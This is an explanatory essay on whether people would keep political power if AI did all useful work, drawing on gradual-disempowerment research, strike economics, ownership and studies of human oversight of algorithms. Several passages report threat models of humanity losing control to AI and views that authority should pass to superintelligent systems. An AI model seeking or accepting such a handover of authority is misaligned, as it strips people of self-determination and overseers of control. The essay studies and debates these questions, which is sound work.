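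## Would people in unneeded jobs keep political power?

Kuwaitis kept their government salaries after the Emir dissolved their parliament, but Kuwait still needed soldiers, police and oil workers. If machines did those jobs too, people in make-work would have even less to bargain with. Some writers expect that nearly everyone, employed or not, would then lose political influence. Critics reply that elections, property or AI itself could protect people.

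### Why governments need their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines replace people. This can happen if companies and governments keep choosing whatever works better and costs less, while those that hold back lose out to the rest, even if no machine ever seizes power.

People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and also just by being needed. A government needs workers whose wages it can tax, officials who carry out its orders and soldiers who will fight for it, so it has reasons to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content even if it doesn't care about them. In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd stopped shooting at demonstrators and joined them, which an army of obedient machines would not have done, and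 the tsar abdicated within a week.

The economy depends on people in a similar way. About 60% of American output pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. People earn most of the money and, by spending it, decide much of what the economy produces. If AI did the work and taxes on AI profits funded the state, neither companies nor the government would have the same reason to look after people.

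Make-work would not restore that reason. Suppose the state pays a gardener $30,000 a year and takes back $6,000 in tax. The gardener pays tax, but abolishing the job would save the state $24,000 a year.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that when people lose influence in one area, this causes them to lose it in others. For example, if an insurance company replaces its clerks with AI, its profits rise, and it can spend more on lobbying against limits on automation and on advertising that presents automation as progress. The clerks' union loses members, and the government collects less tax from wages and more from the company, which makes it reluctant to regulate the company. The next insurer can then replace its clerks more easily. AI may also help governments influence what people read and believe, which would make it harder for people to organize.

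People could stay well off while deciding less and less, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They call it absolute disempowerment when people can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because machines outbid them for land and energy. Their co-author David Duvenaud, a computer scientist, puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, according to Wilbin. By doom he means the destruction of much of what humanity values. The figure is a personal judgment, and the argument can be worth taking seriously even if the odds are much lower.

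### Who would pay the teachers

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. They argue that governments and companies that live on income from AI will stop investing in people, much as many oil-rich governments neglect theirs. They suggest watching how much governments rely on AI companies for revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplied 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine would worry if dependence on AI companies approached those oil levels. But Norway is still a democracy, so reaching its level would be weak evidence that people were losing political power.

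Drago and Laine argue that customers' preference for humans can preserve jobs only if someone pays the workers. Many people expect this preference to save some jobs, and Drago and Laine accept that most parents would prefer a human teacher. But parents without wages can't afford school fees, and a government that doesn't need educated workers has less reason to fund schools.

This argument is convincing about private fees, since relational workers can't live by paying one another unless money comes in from outside. It is less convincing about public schools, because governments also pay for nursing care for people who will never work again, and they do so because voters want it. The argument about teachers therefore holds only if voters have already lost much of their influence.

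### What a strike costs

Borretti considers a more cheerful future in which AI takes today's jobs but everyone finds relational work. He argues that people would still be powerless because they would have no leverage.

Suppose 100 delivery drivers each bring in $500 a day for their employer and earn $300. If they strike, the employer loses $50,000 a day in revenue and saves $30,000 in wages, a net loss of $20,000 a day. A ten-day strike would cost it as much as giving every driver a $20 daily raise for 100 days. The employer has a good reason to settle, and so does the government if shops start to run out of food.

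Suppose the state pays 100 gardeners $300 a day each, although machines could do each gardener's work for $100. If the gardeners strike, the state saves $30,000 a day in wages and spends $10,000 on machines, which leaves it $20,000 ahead. If it leaves the work undone, it saves the full $30,000. The gardeners might embarrass the government by striking, but they can't make it poorer.

A strike by music teachers would fall between these cases. If pupils pay each teacher $300 a day for lessons they value at $400, a strike by 100 teachers leaves the pupils $10,000 a day worse off. The government loses only the tax on the fees, which would matter little if its income came from AI. Borretti gives the similar example of a worldwide strike by podcasters, which he thinks would change nothing.

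He sums up the conditions for a group to have a say in how its country is run:

Power ⇔ (Violence or Work) and Coordination

To hold political power, a group must be able to fight or withhold vital work, and its members must be able to act together. Medieval peasants grew all the food, but they were too poor and scattered to use that leverage. Soviet citizens could read and had telephones, but the state watched and censored their communications. Voters in modern democracies rarely threaten violence, but they do vital work and can organize. Borretti fears that AI would remove all these sources of power at once, because machines would do the vital work, drones would defeat any rebels, and cheap AI analysts could watch every citizen.

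The formula seems to predict that countries would become more authoritarian as people moved from factories to offices, but they did not. Borretti replies that a few essential workers can protect everyone else. About 80% of the French economy is services, but workers in the remaining fifth can still paralyze the country. The firemen on diesel trains likewise relied on colleagues who could stop the railroads. Borretti admits he doesn't much like this reply because it is hard to falsify. The reply implies that democracy could look healthy until machines replaced the last essential workers.

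The formula is also too strict for today's democracies. In April 1977, more than a hundred disabled people and their supporters occupied a federal office in San Francisco for over three weeks to demand rules against discrimination. Few of them could have hurt the economy by stopping work, and they did not threaten violence, but the government signed the rules. Unions helped them, and the officials involved cared what voters thought. Their success shows organized people can win without leverage of their own while elections still matter.

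### Votes, courts and old institutions

A vote counts the same whether or not the voter's work is needed, and a court can order a government to pay someone who produces nothing. American retirees have defended their pensions mainly through elections. Borretti accepts that democracies might survive without needing their voters but thinks the arrangement would be fragile because it would rest mostly on inertia.

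Governments do not always follow public opinion even now. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favored immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% favored a pause in AI development and data center construction until there were safeguards. Austin argues that a handful of executives and officials are making the decisions instead. Lost leverage can't explain this, because most of these people still do work that somebody needs. A country that gets most of its revenue from AI companies would be a better test. If its voters elected a government that raised those companies' taxes, and the companies paid, this would be strong evidence that votes can work without leverage.

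Borretti thinks inertia is the most likely reason his prediction could fail. Everyone with influence might prefer to keep the existing system going, just as people with jobs and guns do now, even though retired voters get much of what they want.

The British monarchy suggests that an institution can survive without keeping its power. The tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't decide what taxes it collects or how the government spends the money. Parliaments could similarly go on meeting while AI systems wrote the laws. However, British kings lost their power through open conflict. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and James II fled the country. People might also resist a transfer of power to machines, provided they could still win.

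One could test whether a parliament still had power by checking how often its members rejected their AI advisers' recommendations and whether those rejections stood. Members who were free to disagree but never did would be a bad sign, though they might simply be getting good advice.

### Owning the machines

People could also live on profits instead of wages. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique its author calls very rough, points out that the income from machines has to go to someone, and by default it goes to their owners. Those owners could have AI invest for them. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it and give it to people.

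But the critique concedes that ownership could become very concentrated. It already is in the United States, where the richest tenth of households own roughly nine tenths of the shares that households hold. The critique's rough guess is that a world in which all humans lose power, despite having AI that does what its owners want, is about a tenth as likely as one in which a small group takes extreme power or misaligned AI causes a catastrophe. This is a serious objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but a gardener in a made-up job would be powerless whether machines or a few hundred shareholders made the decisions.

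Spreading ownership widely would help, but somebody would still have to enforce people's claims. In 2016, for example, Alaska's governor cut the yearly oil dividend to about half of what the usual formula provided, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he could. His successor won in 2018 after promising to restore the full dividend, but the legislature did not agree. Alaskans have kept a dividend, but neither the courts nor an election secured the full amount.

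Shares in people's own names would be harder for a government to take away than a yearly payment. But people can sell them or lose them, as many samurai did with the bonds that replaced their stipends. Someone who lost their shares in an automated economy would have no wage to fall back on, as a worker who loses her savings does today. The case for ownership would be stronger if a widely held fund kept paying its full dividend through a budget crisis.

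### AI that works for citizens

AI could also help people defend their interests. A citizen's own AI system could read every bill, explain how each would affect her and appeal a wrong tax demand in minutes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. It adds that refusing to hand decisions to AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that reliably pursues what people want might serve them better.

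However, different AI systems would serve different people, and the tax office's AI would presumably serve the tax office. Even if a citizen's AI made the better case, the office might keep the money unless a court could make it pay. It would be useful to know whether people who use AI win more appeals against government agencies, and whether the agencies respond by correcting their mistakes or by restricting appeals.

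People can also be treated well without having power. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation with someone at a large AI lab who saw no alternative to rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, but still preferred that to everyone dying. Teslo objects that even optimistic visions like this leave little room for self-determination. People under such a ruler might have excellent health care and pleasant jobs, but they could not change the ruler's mind if it disagreed with them.

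### Whether people would let it happen

Critics also doubt that people would stand by while their influence disappeared. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe losses of influence that reinforce one another but neglect reactions that could stop them. People organize, form rival camps and change their minds. They also react to what they expect, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a sudden social upheaval before the technology arrives.

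There are signs of such a reaction. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data center in their community. Dockworkers used the leverage they still had to limit machines in their 2025 contract. If Borretti is right about the importance of work, workers who secured lasting rights while they could still strike might keep those rights later, but workers who waited until machines had replaced them would have to ask for rights as a favor.

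*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that timing is less of a concern, because a gradual problem leaves time to understand it and powerful AI could help with the response. This is plausible if the early losses are easy to see and reverse, but less reassuring if each loss makes the next one harder to resist, as in the insurance company example.

In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a version of a lecture he gave at Harvard, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, attacks the belief that machines will inevitably take over institutions. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he argued at the lecture that people who held this belief five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has. This is a fair point about the speed of change, but it is less relevant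 to an economy in which machines do every job better. Ball acknowledged that if AI-run companies began to outcompete human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window."

### A job and an office

Some human roles carry power even if nobody needs their output. Judges, jurors and legislators hold offices, which give them authority that other people have to obey. If a conviction requires a unanimous jury, for example, a single juror can prevent one. The law gives the juror this power, whether or not a machine would judge the case better. A gardener has no comparable power, because a machine can cut the grass if the gardener stops work.

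A society that wanted people to keep some power could therefore reserve certain offices for them. Many governments already try a modest version of this by requiring a person to review an algorithm's decisions. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some banned fully automated decisions, while others required that officials be free to overrule the algorithm or have a meaningful part in the decision.

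Green found little evidence that people could do what these policies asked. Reviewers often defer to the algorithm, and when they do overrule it, they frequently make the decision worse or add their own biases. Requiring human review can also do harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe and lets its designers blame the reviewer. Green proposed that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then be able to review the plan and reject it.

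Later research mostly supports this. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the person was better alone and worsen them when the AI was. In an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, published in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were about as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

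Reviewers can do better when they have information the machine lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault had made a tool show some wrong risk scores. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the scores that were wrong. Besides the scores, they had the caller's account and the family's records. If machines did every job better, a reviewer would rarely have such an advantage.

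### When a human office gives real agency

If machines make better decisions than people, reserving decisions for people leads to more mistakes. Suppose a machine deciding which defendants to release before trial would be wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and a judge in 150. A judge who always followed her own opinion would make 100 more mistakes than the machine, some of which would keep harmless people in jail. She could avoid these extra mistakes by always approving the machine's decision, but then she would have no real power. As machines improve, it will become harder to defend a judge who disagrees with them.

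This problem is smaller for decisions about what people want. If a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a library, a machine can estimate the costs and perhaps predict how residents will vote, but they are still entitled to choose the one it predicts they will enjoy less. Legislatures and citizens' assemblies are therefore better candidates for human control than safety inspections. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, to set the pace of AI development.

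Such an assembly would give people agency only if its decisions had consequences. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalizing abortion, parliament called a referendum, and in 2018 about 66% of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. Both groups did serious work, but the French members had much less control over what happened to it. A global assembly independent of every government would also have the problem that no government was required to consider its proposals.

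Office holders also need protection. In 1670, an English judge locked up a jury without food or heat because it would not convict two Quaker preachers, William Penn and William Mead. When the jurors still refused, he fined them and sent them to prison until they paid. One of them, Edward Bushel, challenged his imprisonment, and a higher court ruled that judges could not punish jurors for their verdict. Without that protection, jurors would have little power whenever the state cared about the result. Citizens who depended on income from make-work jobs that officials could cancel would be in a similarly weak position.

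There could be enough public offices for everyone if people took turns. In a country of 50 million adults, giving each person one year of service in a fifty-year adult life would require a million seats at any time. No parliament has nearly that many, but local councils, juries and school boards could provide many of them. Most people would still need something else to do in the other 49 years, so rotation would do more for their political influence than for their daily sense of purpose.

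Someone has to enforce these rules. Kuwait's parliament had real authority until the Emir suspended it, and police and soldiers obeyed him. If machines replaced the police and soldiers, the power of human offices would depend on whose orders the machines followed. A court would be much stronger if security robots refused orders that it had ruled illegal, and if no single person could change that. Otherwise the government could ignore the court's rulings.

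### The dispute of November 2026

AI company leaders have begun to argue publicly about which decisions people should keep. Mills (2026) reported on November 25, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favored leaving decisions to AI where lives or safety are at stake. A company spokesperson replied that Amodei has often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

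Other executives had already objected to such a transfer. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's Sam Altman called the idea of a gradual handover terrible. Amodei answered the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ..." *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its original report.

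All of these companies sell systems that replace human work, so their leaders have a commercial interest in reassuring the public. Their stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggests, since Amodei and Altman both say people should stay in charge of government. Amodei opposes AI governing society but often favors AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

The distinction is clear for cars and drugs but less so inside a government, where officials exercise much of the state's power through ordinary tasks. An AI system that handles a disability claim from beginning to end completes a task and also decides whether somebody can pay the rent. Whether people still govern in such a case depends on whether the claimant can appeal to a person with the authority, time and information to reverse the decision.
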